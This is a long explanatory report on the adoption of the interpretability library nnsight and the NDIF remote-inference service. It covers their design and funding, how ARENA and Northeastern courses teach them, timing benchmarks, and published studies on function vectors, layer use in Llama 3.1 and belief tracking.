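# Adoption of nnsight and NDIF in interpretability teaching and published research

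## What nnsight and NDIF do, and what counts as using them

nnsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing the values that a neural network computes while it runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US publicly funded service that hosts large language models and runs nnsight experiments on them. Both serve interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use nnsight alone or with NDIF, and courses teach it, among them ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training programme whose exercises are free online.

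The two tools come from David Bau's group at Northeastern University. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the nnsight code repository to October 2023. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes both the library and the service, and appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern to build NDIF, paid in instalments. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists a term of May 2024 to April 2028 and $6.19 million committed by August 2025. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois supplies the computers, and NDIF develops its user community with PIT-UN, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. Open Philanthropy and Manifund, two funders of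 AI safety work, also supported some of the 2024 paper's authors.

Two obstacles prompted the project. Commercial services such as ChatGPT let users send and receive text but hide the computation in between. Researchers can inspect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the largest need hardware that few researchers have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, and their survey of the literature found that most interpretability research still used much weaker models. A post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, had argued shortly before the grant that renting machines for open models of that size would cost individual researchers too much. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*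 describes the remedy as having scientists "study shared neural networks" instead of each running a copy. This doesn't help researchers study closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude unless their owners choose to offer the same kind of access.

### Three neurons and a lie

The paper illustrates nnsight with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The prompt is "The truth is the". Forcing three neurons to a high value makes the model continue with "lie" rather than "truth". With the variable names spelled out, the experiment looks like this:

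```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
down_proj = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
truth_neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    down_proj.input[:, -1, truth_neurons] = 10
    result = model.output.save()

next_token = result["logits"][:, -1].argmax()
print(model.tokenizer.decode(next_token))
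```

`LanguageModel` wraps a model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, together with the tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads. The next line picks out one component. Every layer of Llama contains a block of neurons, and `down_proj` is the matrix multiplication that passes their values on to the rest of the network. Its input is therefore the list of that layer's activations, the numbers the neurons have just produced. (Python counts from zero, so layer 16 is the seventeenth.)

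The `with` line opens the tracing context, the block in which a user states what to read, change or save during the run. The first line inside it is the intervention, a change to an activation. The colon selects every prompt in the batch, here only one, and `-1` selects the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. `truth_neurons` selects the three neurons whose activations are set to 10, and all other neurons keep their original values.

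Values inside the block disappear when it closes, unless the user marks them with `.save()`. Here, `.save()` keeps the model's final output, which includes a score for every possible next token. The last two lines, ordinary Python outside the block, take the highest-scoring token and turn it back into text. `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF; without it, the same code runs on the user's own machine.

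Plain PyTorch, the framework nnsight is built on, can also do this with hooks. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a component, and PyTorch calls it whenever that component runs.

```python
def set_neurons(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, truth_neurons] = 10

handle = down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
result = model(**tokenizer("The truth is the", return_tensors="pt"))
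handle.remove()
```

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines for the hook version's intervention and three for nnsight's. The difference is small for one edit but grows when an experiment edits dozens of places, because each needs its own hook. A researcher who forgets the last line of the hook version also leaves the neurons set to 10 for every later run. More importantly, the hook version needs the model to be in memory that the researcher controls, and nnsight's does not.

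### How an experiment reaches NDIF and comes back

In the paper's design, nnsight can send an experiment elsewhere because it records the tracing context's operations in an "intervention graph" instead of running them immediately. Each operation returns a proxy, a stand-in for a value that does not exist yet.

The formal definition represents the model's computation as a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*). The nodes in *V* hold values, the nodes in *A* apply operations to them, and the edges in *E* connect values to operations and operations to values without forming a loop. A user's edit is a second, small graph *C*′ with nodes *V*′ and *A*′. It is joined to the model by getters, which are edges from *V* to *A*′ that carry values into the edit, and setters, which are edges from *V*′ to *A* that carry results back into the model. In the three-neuron case, a getter reads the input activations of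 `down_proj`, the edit overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the altered activations to `down_proj`. Another getter collects the final output for saving.

An edit cannot write to a place that affects the value it read, because that would create a loop in the combined graph. For example, using a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 takes two runs, because layer 20 depends on layer 5 within a single run. Activation patching, a standard technique, uses separate runs in this way, copying an activation from one into another.

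nnsight writes the finished graph in the text format JSON and sends it to NDIF's front-end server, where a router forwards it to the machines holding the requested model. NDIF splits the parameters of a very large model across many GPUs, and each GPU receives the whole graph and executes it alongside its slice of the model. The first GPU group gathers the results and stores them. NDIF then notifies the user's computer that the job is done, and nnsight downloads the results into the variables that the user named. It downloads only values marked with `.save()`, so a researcher can save time by computing a summary number on the server and fetching only that, rather than gigabytes of activations.

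Running a model on NDIF requires a free API key, according to its *Get Started*, and nnsight loads only an outline of the model on the user's computer, without its weights. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, documentation for AI coding assistants, lists the stages a user sees on screen: received, queued, dispatched, running, completed. Users can also group several runs into one session, so the runs wait in the queue only once.

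On a conventional research cluster, each scientist reserves machines, loads a private copy of the model, and holds the hardware until finished. NDIF keeps one loaded copy of each model for all users to share, and a job may occupy it for less than a second. This sharing works only if one person's edits cannot affect another's results. In the paper's design, each intervention applies to a single run and leaves the model's own computation graph unchanged, and users who want to work on the parameters get a copy of them.

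NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the project's home page as of June 2026, lists 32 GPUs for the whole service, in one node of eight Nvidia H200s and six nodes of four A40s, all part of NCSA's Delta system. It lists Llama 3.1 70B and 8B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm", which presumably means that NDIF loads them on request. The H200 node's memory supports this reading, because it totals roughly 1,130 gigabytes and the 405B model's weights take up about 810 at the usual 16-bit precision, which leaves too little room for DeepSeek R1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, a page from April 2026, adds that other models can be deployed on demand and gives gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell as examples. NDIF's offering is notable more for the size of its models than for their newness, since Llama 3.1 dates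 from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025.

### The redesign in version 0.5

Much of the paper's description of how the library works is out of date. Proxies were awkward to program with because they were stand-ins with no actual value to test or print. Version 0.4, released in February 2025, eased this by allowing ordinary `if` statements and `for` loops in the tracing context. NDIF prereleased version 0.5 on 20 June 2025, promising "no more proxies!" and the ability to run any code in that context.

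According to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2, nnsight now captures the block's source code and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a component's input or output, the thread waits until the model reaches that component and a PyTorch hook delivers the real value. nnsight now relies on these hooks internally, but users don't have to write them. In the three-neuron example, the thread waits for layer 16, receives the actual activations, writes the three 10s, and waits again for the final output.

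The three lines in the tracing context look the same as before, but their order now matters. Code that accesses layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had argued that researchers cannot safely share one model on a system that runs their arbitrary code, and had offered the intervention graph as the safe alternative. Because the redesign in version 0.5 accepts arbitrary Python, the paper's argument does not by itself show that the current service is safe.

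The current version is 0.8.4, which the Python package index dates to 23 November 2026. The examples on NDIF's *nnsight* page for this version load models with `TransformersModel` instead of `LanguageModel`. In the 0.6.2 examples, a GPT-2 layer returns a bundle whose first item, `output[0]`, holds the activations for all prompts. In the 0.8.4 examples, the layer returns those activations directly, so `output[0]` would select only the first prompt's activations, possibly without an error message. Notebooks from 2024 may need changes to give correct results.

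### Four kinds of adoption

"Using nnsight" covers several activities that leave different traces:

- Citing the paper: a publication lists *NNsight and NDIF* among its references.
- Running nnsight locally: someone traces a model on hardware they control, whether a laptop, a university cluster or a rented GPU.
- Running on NDIF: the experiment executes on NDIF's machines.
- Learning or teaching with nnsight: someone works through, writes or presents course material that uses it.

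One project can fall under all four. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends developing a method locally on a small model and then running the same code remotely on a large one, so a single paper may well include both local and remote runs. The same page asks for the same citation whichever tool a researcher used, so a citation cannot show where the computation ran. Showing that requires a statement in the paper, or code in which `remote=True` produced a reported result. A script whose remote option was left off is evidence of local use only.

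A paper that mentions nnsight only under related work counts as citing it, not using it. By the same rule, the nnsight paper cites Penzai but doesn't use it, because it describes Penzai, a library for a different framework, and leaves it out of its benchmarks.

A paper may import nnsight in its published code without citing it. Such a paper counts as local use, or as NDIF use if the runs were remote, but a citation count will miss it. The import alone is weak evidence of use, since research code often contains leftovers from abandoned attempts. A call to `trace` in the code that produced one of the paper's results is conclusive.

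Use of nnsight through another library is harder to see. *nnterp* (2025) presents a thin layer over nnsight that gives the parts of models from 21 families the same names, so that one script works on all of them. Anyone who runs nnterp is also running nnsight, whether or not they mention it, so that counts as local use. Using nnterp did not imply using NDIF in 2025, when its developers were still exploring support for remote execution. Pyvene, another intervention library, can run on top of nnsight but can also run without it, so a paper that used pyvene counts only if its code shows that pyvene ran on nnsight.

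People can also run nnsight remotely without using NDIF. NDIF publishes its server software for others to install, and *eDIF* (2025) reports on a European pilot service whose participants ran nnsight experiments remotely. Their work counts as remote nnsight use outside NDIF. People can also use NDIF without writing nnsight code. Workbench, a web application that NDIF opened for public testing in October 2025, lets them run experiments on NDIF's models from a browser.

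## How ARENA and other courses teach nnsight

ARENA runs as a four- to five-week bootcamp for people who want to do technical AI safety work. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counts eight in-person runs by August 2026 and lists 33 exercise sets. One set, 1.3.2, "Function Vectors & Model Steering", teaches nnsight.

Callum McDougall, ARENA's creator, wrote the set to replicate *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) and to introduce nnsight, much as an earlier set introduces TransformerLens, another interpretability library. The paper comes from the group that makes nnsight, which is independent of ARENA. By McDougall's account, the work began with an NDIF demo notebook, which supplied the basic syntax, and then went through the paper section by section, most of it in one weekend. McDougall was learning nnsight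 at the same time, with help from some of the paper's authors and from the nnsight Discord channel.

### An antonym task in GPT-J

*Steering & function vectors*, a page from an independent study course that follows ARENA, divides the set into four parts: an introduction to nnsight, hidden states that encode a task, function vectors, and steering vectors. A hidden state is the vector of activations that a layer outputs for one token. The introduction covers how to open a tracing context, save a hidden state and read the model's predicted next token.

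In the second part, students use GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, to test whether a hidden state can encode a task. Given the prompt "old:young, vanish:appear, dark:", a model like this continues with something like "light". The prompt doesn't say that the task is to give opposites, so the model has to infer this from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. If the model has inferred the task by the last colon, the hidden state there may encode it.

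That hidden state also contains information about the word "dark". To isolate the task, the student runs many antonym prompts with different words and averages their hidden states at the last token. The student then adds this average to the hidden state of a prompt without examples, such as "encode:", and checks whether the model answers "decode". In the syntax of nnsight 0.6, the experiment looks roughly like this:

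```python
layer = model.transformer.h[8]

with model.trace(prompts_with_examples):
    h = layer.output[0][:, -1].mean(dim=0).save()

with model.trace(prompts_without_examples):
    layer.output[0][:, -1] += h
    scores = model.lm_head.output[:, -1].save()
```

In the first block, `mean(dim=0)` averages the last-token hidden states over the prompts. The second block adds this average at the same layer and saves the scores for the next token.

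In nnsight 0.8.4, `output[0]` selects only the first prompt, so `[:, -1]` would select the last number in each token's vector instead of the last token. The code should still run, but its result would be meaningless.

McDougall first planned extraction and insertion as two separate exercises, then realised that nnsight could combine them in a single run. Students now do each step separately and then merge their code.

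Ben-Adeola (2024), an independent researcher, explained ARENA's code in a conference talk, using layer 8 as the example. The code averages the hidden states inside the tracing context, which keeps the download small. It then runs the prompts without examples twice, once unchanged for comparison and once with the average added. Without the average, the model mostly repeats the word in the prompt, such as "minimum" after "minimum". Adding the average turns some answers into antonyms. Students shouldn't expect more than that at this stage, since Todd and colleagues got the right antonym 24.3% of the time when they added the average at layer 12.

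### How to build a function vector

A hidden state mixes together everything the model has computed so far. The third part of the set looks for the task in something smaller, the attention heads, which are the components that move information from one token to another. For the last token, layer ℓ of the model computes

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + *m*(ℓ) + Σⱼ *a*(ℓ, *j*)

where *h* is the hidden state, *m* is the output of the layer's neurons, and *a*(ℓ, *j*) is the output of its attention head *j*. Each layer adds to a running total. A researcher can therefore sum the outputs of a few heads from one set of prompts and add the sum to the running total for another prompt.

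Todd and colleagues select the heads by activation patching:

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many correct prompts for a task *t*. Call this average *ā*ₜ.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, for example "old:appear, vanish:young, dark:". The examples no longer demonstrate the task, so the model usually gives the right answer a lower probability.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average *ā*ₜ, and measure how far the probability of the right answer rises.
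4. Average this rise over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.

In symbols, the effect of one head on one shuffled prompt is

effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If replacing a head raised the probability of "light" from 10% to 15%, for instance, its effect would be 0.05. GPT-J has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), and Todd and colleagues kept the top 10. With *A* as the set of selected heads, the function vector for task *t* is the sum of their average outputs:

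*v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ₜ(head), summed over the heads in *A*

Every task uses the same ten heads, so an antonym vector and an English-to-French vector differ only because those heads produce different average outputs on the two kinds of prompt.

The paper's main comparison covers six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues added each function vector about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J. The average accuracies were:

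| Model | No examples | No examples, with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Adding an average hidden state, the simpler method from the second part of the exercises, reached only 9.5% accuracy in GPT-J without examples and 79.5% with shuffled ones, which gives students a good reason to go on to the third part. The test included only questions that GPT-J had answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so 57.5% is a share of the questions it could already answer with examples.

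The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt of the form 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a vector in the last layers has much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computation in later layers that produces the answer, rather than supplying the answer itself.

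### Steering GPT-2 XL

In the fourth part, students switch to GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and work with steering vectors. According to *Steering & function vectors*, this part reproduces work by Alex Turner and colleagues.

Students can build a steering vector without searching over heads. They run a short prompt such as " wedding", save the hidden states at one layer, multiply them by a chosen coefficient, and add them at the same layer while the model continues a different text. The continuation then drifts towards weddings. A common variant subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "Love" minus "Hate". This should remove much of what the two share and leave a direction for sentiment.

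The student has to choose the layer and the coefficient. The study course has pairs of students write down the layer, token position and scale before each run, which makes it harder to settle on a setting just because it gave an amusing result.

### Which parts need NDIF

No part of the set strictly requires NDIF. *Steering & function vectors* estimates that GPT-J needs about 12 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, so students can run the first three parts on one large GPU or send them to NDIF. They must run GPT-2 XL themselves, because NDIF doesn't host it. Students without a suitable GPU can rent one, and Kaieda notes that ARENA's instructions cover three rental companies and Google Colab, which runs notebooks in the browser.

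The study course advises students to check first that GPT-J is live if they want to use NDIF. NDIF's home page did not list GPT-J among its models in June 2026, though NDIF can load others on request. A student who has finished set 1.3.2 has therefore learned nnsight but may never have used NDIF.

### How far the GPT-J result carries over

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), a paper at ACL, a major conference on language processing, tested whether different models work the same way and found that they often don't. A student who sees ten heads carry a task in GPT-J may therefore be wrong to assume that the same is true of other models.

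They tested function vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, with models drawn from a pool of 36. The pool covered 14 model families and sizes from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and task, they compared accuracy with a function vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples. They tried every layer, and ran the test once with settings close to the original paper's and once with a wide search that varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplied the vector by 0.5 to 64.

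| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Combinations, default settings | Combinations, after search |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 47% | 76% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% |

The default settings may slightly understate how well the original method works on the largest models, because Da Silva and colleagues used at most 64 heads there, whereas Todd and colleagues used 100 for Llama 2 70B. The search removes this problem, but even with the search, nearly a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy.

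The study also found that a few heads are not always enough. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capitals of countries had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation out of English generally needed more heads than translation into English. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and training but didn't find one, and they lacked the resources for controlled experiments.

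Two other methods had similar trouble. Task vectors, which replace a hidden state with one taken from a prompt that contains examples, reached 90% of the accuracy of five-example prompts in 35% of combinations. DoLa, which compares a model's early and late predictions to make its answers more factual, clearly helped the first Llama model and helped Pythia somewhat, but did little for the others. The study did not test the kind of steering vector that ARENA students build in GPT-2 XL.

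None of this contradicts the GPT-J exercise. A student can fairly conclude that a small set of heads in GPT-J carries enough information to trigger several simple tasks, and Todd and colleagues found the same in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2. But ten heads, or a layer a third of the way up, may not work in a new model, so the student would need to search again. nnsight makes this fairly easy because the code for a new model differs mainly in the names of its components.

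### nnsight in the rest of ARENA

In early 2026, ARENA added eight exercise sets on topics from linear probes to investigator agents. Its descriptions of them mention other tools but not nnsight. One set uses the library circuit-tracer to study how a model's internal features affect each other, and another uses inspect-ai and Petri to build agents that test other models. Students also write their own hooks to build attribution graphs and to run activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Students could have used nnsight for some of this work. The notebooks may import libraries that the descriptions leave out, but the descriptions suggest that nnsight has not spread much beyond set 1.3.2.

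Many ARENA students may not reach that set. Kaieda reports that the README in ARENA's repository marks everything in the interpretability chapter after the first two sets as optional, though the README may be out of date. The second set teaches TransformerLens, so students are likely to learn that library first and may never learn nnsight. Kaieda, for example, followed the first two sets with one on superposition and planned to study sparse autoencoders next.

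### Teaching by nnsight's makers

The most extensive course from nnsight's developers is "Neural Mechanics" at Northeastern. According to Northeastern University (2026), each team has a PhD student from outside computer science, one or more computer science or machine learning students, and a mentor from Bau's lab. The team picks a concept from the PhD student's field, studies how language models encode it, and writes a paper intended for a major conference. Week 5 covers activation patching and function vectors, and Eric Todd, first author of the function vectors paper, was scheduled to give a guest lecture in week 12.

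In *Week 2* of Northeastern University's course, which covers steering, students search Neuronpedia, an online database of language model features, for features related to humour. These features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable parts. In a notebook that runs through NDIF, students add a humour feature to the model's activations while it answers prompts such as "What's a banana?". They try strengths from 0.5 to 5, and then −1 to see whether the answers become less funny.

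For their own projects, students write 10 to 20 pairs of prompts, with their concept present in one prompt of each pair and absent from the other. They use the difference between the two sets' average activations as a steering vector and compare it with features from Neuronpedia. This goes further than the ARENA exercise because students have to find out whether steering works for a concept that nobody has prepared for them.

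The course schedule links recordings of the introduction and the first five weekly lectures, so teaching took place. Final papers were due on 22 April 2026, but the deadline doesn't show how many teams finished or which of them used NDIF for their results.

NDIF also publishes tutorials for people outside Northeastern. It released a tutorial on image-generating models in May 2025. In early July, NDIF (2025) announced its first paper-replication tutorial, a notebook that walks through the main figures of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). A series of "mini paper" tutorials followed later that month, and a series of recorded research talks began in August. These release dates don't show how many people worked through the materials.

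NDIF also gives no attendance figures for most of its workshops. Its *Get Involved* page describes one in which undergraduate and graduate students practise interventions on large language models, but doesn't say how many attended. In August 2025, NDIF demonstrated both tools at the New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, for which the organisers expected more than 200 people. That figure covers the whole event, and those who watched the demonstration did not necessarily learn to use nnsight.

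NDIF's work with the university network PIT-UN at first focused more on advice than training. *Public Interest Technology* (2024), an update from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), invited people to join an NDIF advisory group. The group was to meet online every quarter and in person once, in November 2024, to help NDIF's tools serve interdisciplinary research in the public interest. The update describes only plans, so it is not evidence that anyone at the member universities later taught nnsight.

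With the browser application Workbench, a class can use NDIF without learning nnsight. NDIF says the application runs both in the background, and advertised it as a way to look inside a 405-billion-parameter model. It could suit people such as the non-programmers on an interdisciplinary team.

### Independent tutorials and study groups

People with no evident tie to Northeastern have produced their own material, much of it based on ARENA. In the slides for the talk *Python for LLM Research* (2024), Ben-Adeola credited ARENA for the code and results, and also told the audience that many of the talk's concepts came from ARENA. This is direct evidence that someone outside the project had learned from ARENA by the year after nnsight's first release.

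*ARENA in 12 weeks*, the independent course that includes *Steering & function vectors*, assigns set 1.3.2 to week 11, with the three parts on GPT-J as core work and work on GPT-2 XL as optional. *Model Steering*, a notebook for a session on steering language models, installs nnsight and sae-lens, a library for sparse autoencoders. *Useful starting code for interpretability*, a community list of notebooks, includes one that uses nnsight on Mamba, a language model architecture other than the usual transformer. nnsight is well suited to this because it works with PyTorch models in general.

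Study groups are weaker evidence. *ARENA*, a participant's web page, describes a group that worked on ARENA's materials at "RC", probably the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York. Membership of such a group doesn't show that a person learned nnsight, because only one of the 33 sets to choose from is devoted to it.

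## What published papers have done with nnsight and NDIF

NDIF's developers justified the service by pointing to a gap between the models that interpretability researchers study and the best open-weight models available to them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured this gap in a literature survey that started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 overview of the field by Javier Ferrando and colleagues. They removed works without model experiments, works from before 2019, and papers that experimented only on closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, leaving 184 papers.

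The model with the most parameters in each paper was matched to its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. In 2019–2020, the median released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey recorded only the largest model in each paper, so it overstates how much of the research was done on large models. A paper that did most of its work on GPT-2 and checked one result on a 70-billion-parameter model counts as a study of the larger one. Older BERT-style models had no MMLU results, so the survey made rough estimates of their scores from models of similar size.

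The bigger weakness is that the survey shows which models researchers chose but not why. Small models need little compute, but they are also easier to analyse thoroughly, and there are more earlier results to compare with. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say only that engineering and infrastructure may explain part of the gap. They also suggest that capable mid-sized models such as Yi-34B, which a well-equipped lab can run without NDIF, could help close it.

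### How fast the tools are

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed nnsight against TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, which are also intervention libraries. Each library loaded a model on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and then ran activation patching on 32 prompts from a standard test in which the model must identify which of two people receives something.

| Library | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Gemma 7B | Patching Llama 3.1 8B | Loading Llama 3.1 8B |
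|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | 0.073 s | 0.227 s | 0.335 s | 6.0 s |
| baukit | 0.073 s | 0.220 s | 0.352 s | 4.5 s |
| pyvene | 0.074 s | 0.222 s | 0.348 s | 5.7 s |
| TransformerLens | 0.205 s | 0.208 s | 0.332 s | 20.6 s |

Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose nnsight over pyvene or baukit. TransformerLens takes longer to load a model, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format, and was also slower to patch GPT-2 XL. *nnterp* cites these tests as evidence that nnsight matches or beats TransformerLens. That is nearly right, but nnsight took about 9% longer to patch Gemma 7B.

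The comparison between local and remote execution used two Llama models and OPT, a family of open-weight models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The table shows some of the times in seconds.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Setup, NDIF | One patching batch, own machine | One patching batch, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
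| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution saves time for models of about 3 billion parameters and up. Their measurements don't quite support that threshold, because NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters when counting the time to load the model and run one batch. Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every model size, since the request and results have to travel over a network, so the whole saving comes from not having to load the model.

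By these figures, a researcher who loads a model once and runs many batches will do better locally after about 28 batches with OPT 66B and about 114 with Llama 3.1 70B. NDIF users can also expect to wait for each other. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people sending requests to one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, because the server handled requests one after another.

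They also compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model across volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it edits hidden states on the server, while Petals has to send them to the user's computer and back.

These differences would matter little to someone who owns four H100s. People who can't load the model at all stand to gain the most, but a timing test can't measure that benefit because it needs a local run for comparison. People who want to try a quick idea on a large model also gain, because loading the model takes far longer than running the experiment.

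Two papers from May 2025 describe their hardware in enough detail to tell where most of their models ran. NDIF counts 32 papers that used its service, so these two examples are not a representative sample.

### How Llama 3.1 uses its layers

Csordás and colleagues at Stanford asked what the extra layers of a deep model are for. They confirmed for 132 open models that deeper models generally perform better. One explanation is that more layers let a model build complicated results from simpler ones. Another is that a deep model does the same work as a shallow one in smaller steps.

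Most of the main experiments ran on Llama 3.1 70B through nnsight and NDIF, usually with ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The group first compared the size of each layer's addition to the hidden state with the size of the hidden state itself. The additions shrink sharply around the middle of the model and stay small until the last few layers.

The main intervention skips a layer. In nnsight, this amounts to reading what goes into the layer and writing it over what comes out, so the layer adds nothing. The group then measured how much each later layer's own addition changed. If *c*(ℓ) is what layer ℓ normally adds and *c*′(ℓ) is what it adds after the skip, then

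change = ‖*c*(ℓ) − *c*′(ℓ)‖ / ‖*c*(ℓ)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that the later layer did exactly what it would have done anyway. The group kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so a strong dependence in even one place would show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them, although it still changed the model's prediction for the current token.

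A variant of the experiment skipped a layer only for the early part of the text and measured the effect only on the tokens that followed. If the layer computes an intermediate result that the model uses later, skipping it should disrupt those tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top.

Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half of the model's layers mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. To check this, they applied the model's final prediction step to the hidden states of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. The predictions began to converge on the final answer at about the depth where skipping layers stopped mattering for later tokens.

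Harder problems might still need more layers. To test this, the group calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

*d* = Σ ℓ · *e*(ℓ) / Σ *e*(ℓ)

Here *e*(ℓ) is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on later computation. The score should rise with difficulty if harder problems rely more on late layers, but it didn't rise for harder competition maths problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts.

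In a separate experiment, the group trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which is consistent with the larger model spreading similar computation across more layers. The experiment took 80 GPU-days on the group's own hardware and covered only one pair of models.

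The result held for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but it doesn't extend to all transformers. One Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, used its layers differently. Small models that the group trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps of a calculation, so something about how large language models learn may explain the Llama result.

### How models keep track of characters' beliefs

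In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model answers questions about what a character in a story believes. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

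Prakash and colleagues first tested 15 models on such questions. Only Llama 3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct got more than 80% right both with and without statements about who could see whom. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got only 31% right when the story included those statements. A researcher limited to the smaller Llama models would have had little reliable behaviour to explain, although the Qwen result shows that a 14B model can do the task.

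Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. When the story mentions coffee, the model stores the labels for Carla and the cup alongside the label "second drink". To answer the question about Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to retrieve "second drink", then looks back at the second drink in the story to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

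They tested this with activation patching, using nnsight for all three models. In one experiment, beer comes first and coffee second in the original story, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time.

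In Llama 3 70B, the result depends on the layer:

- After layer 56, the answer changes to "tea". By then the hidden state contains the retrieved word. This happened in all 80 pairs of stories.
- Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changes to "beer".

"Beer" is the wrong answer to the original question, and the word doesn't appear in the tea story. If the copied hidden state contained a drink's name, the model should have answered "tea". "Beer" makes sense only if the hidden state contains something like "the first drink", which the model then looks up in the original story. This is strong evidence for the proposed labels, because the explanation predicted a result that would otherwise be surprising.

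Similar experiments on the earlier steps showed that the labels for characters and objects appear at their own words between layers 20 and 34, and alongside the drinks between layers 33 and 38.

When the story says that Bob can see Carla, another lookback seems to retrieve information about what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues located this step too, but couldn't determine exactly what it retrieves. Their best guess is Carla's label.

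They also looked for smaller parts of the hidden state that carry each label. They broke the hidden states from 500 examples into separate directions, then trained a mask to select the ones that matter. In Llama 3 70B, patching only the selected part worked about as well as patching the whole hidden state. They did not repeat this for the 405B model or Qwen, citing limited computing resources, so the evidence for those two models comes only from patching whole hidden states. The obstacle was probably the amount of computation rather than a missing feature in nnsight, which can train components remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give example code for doing so on Llama 3.1 405B.

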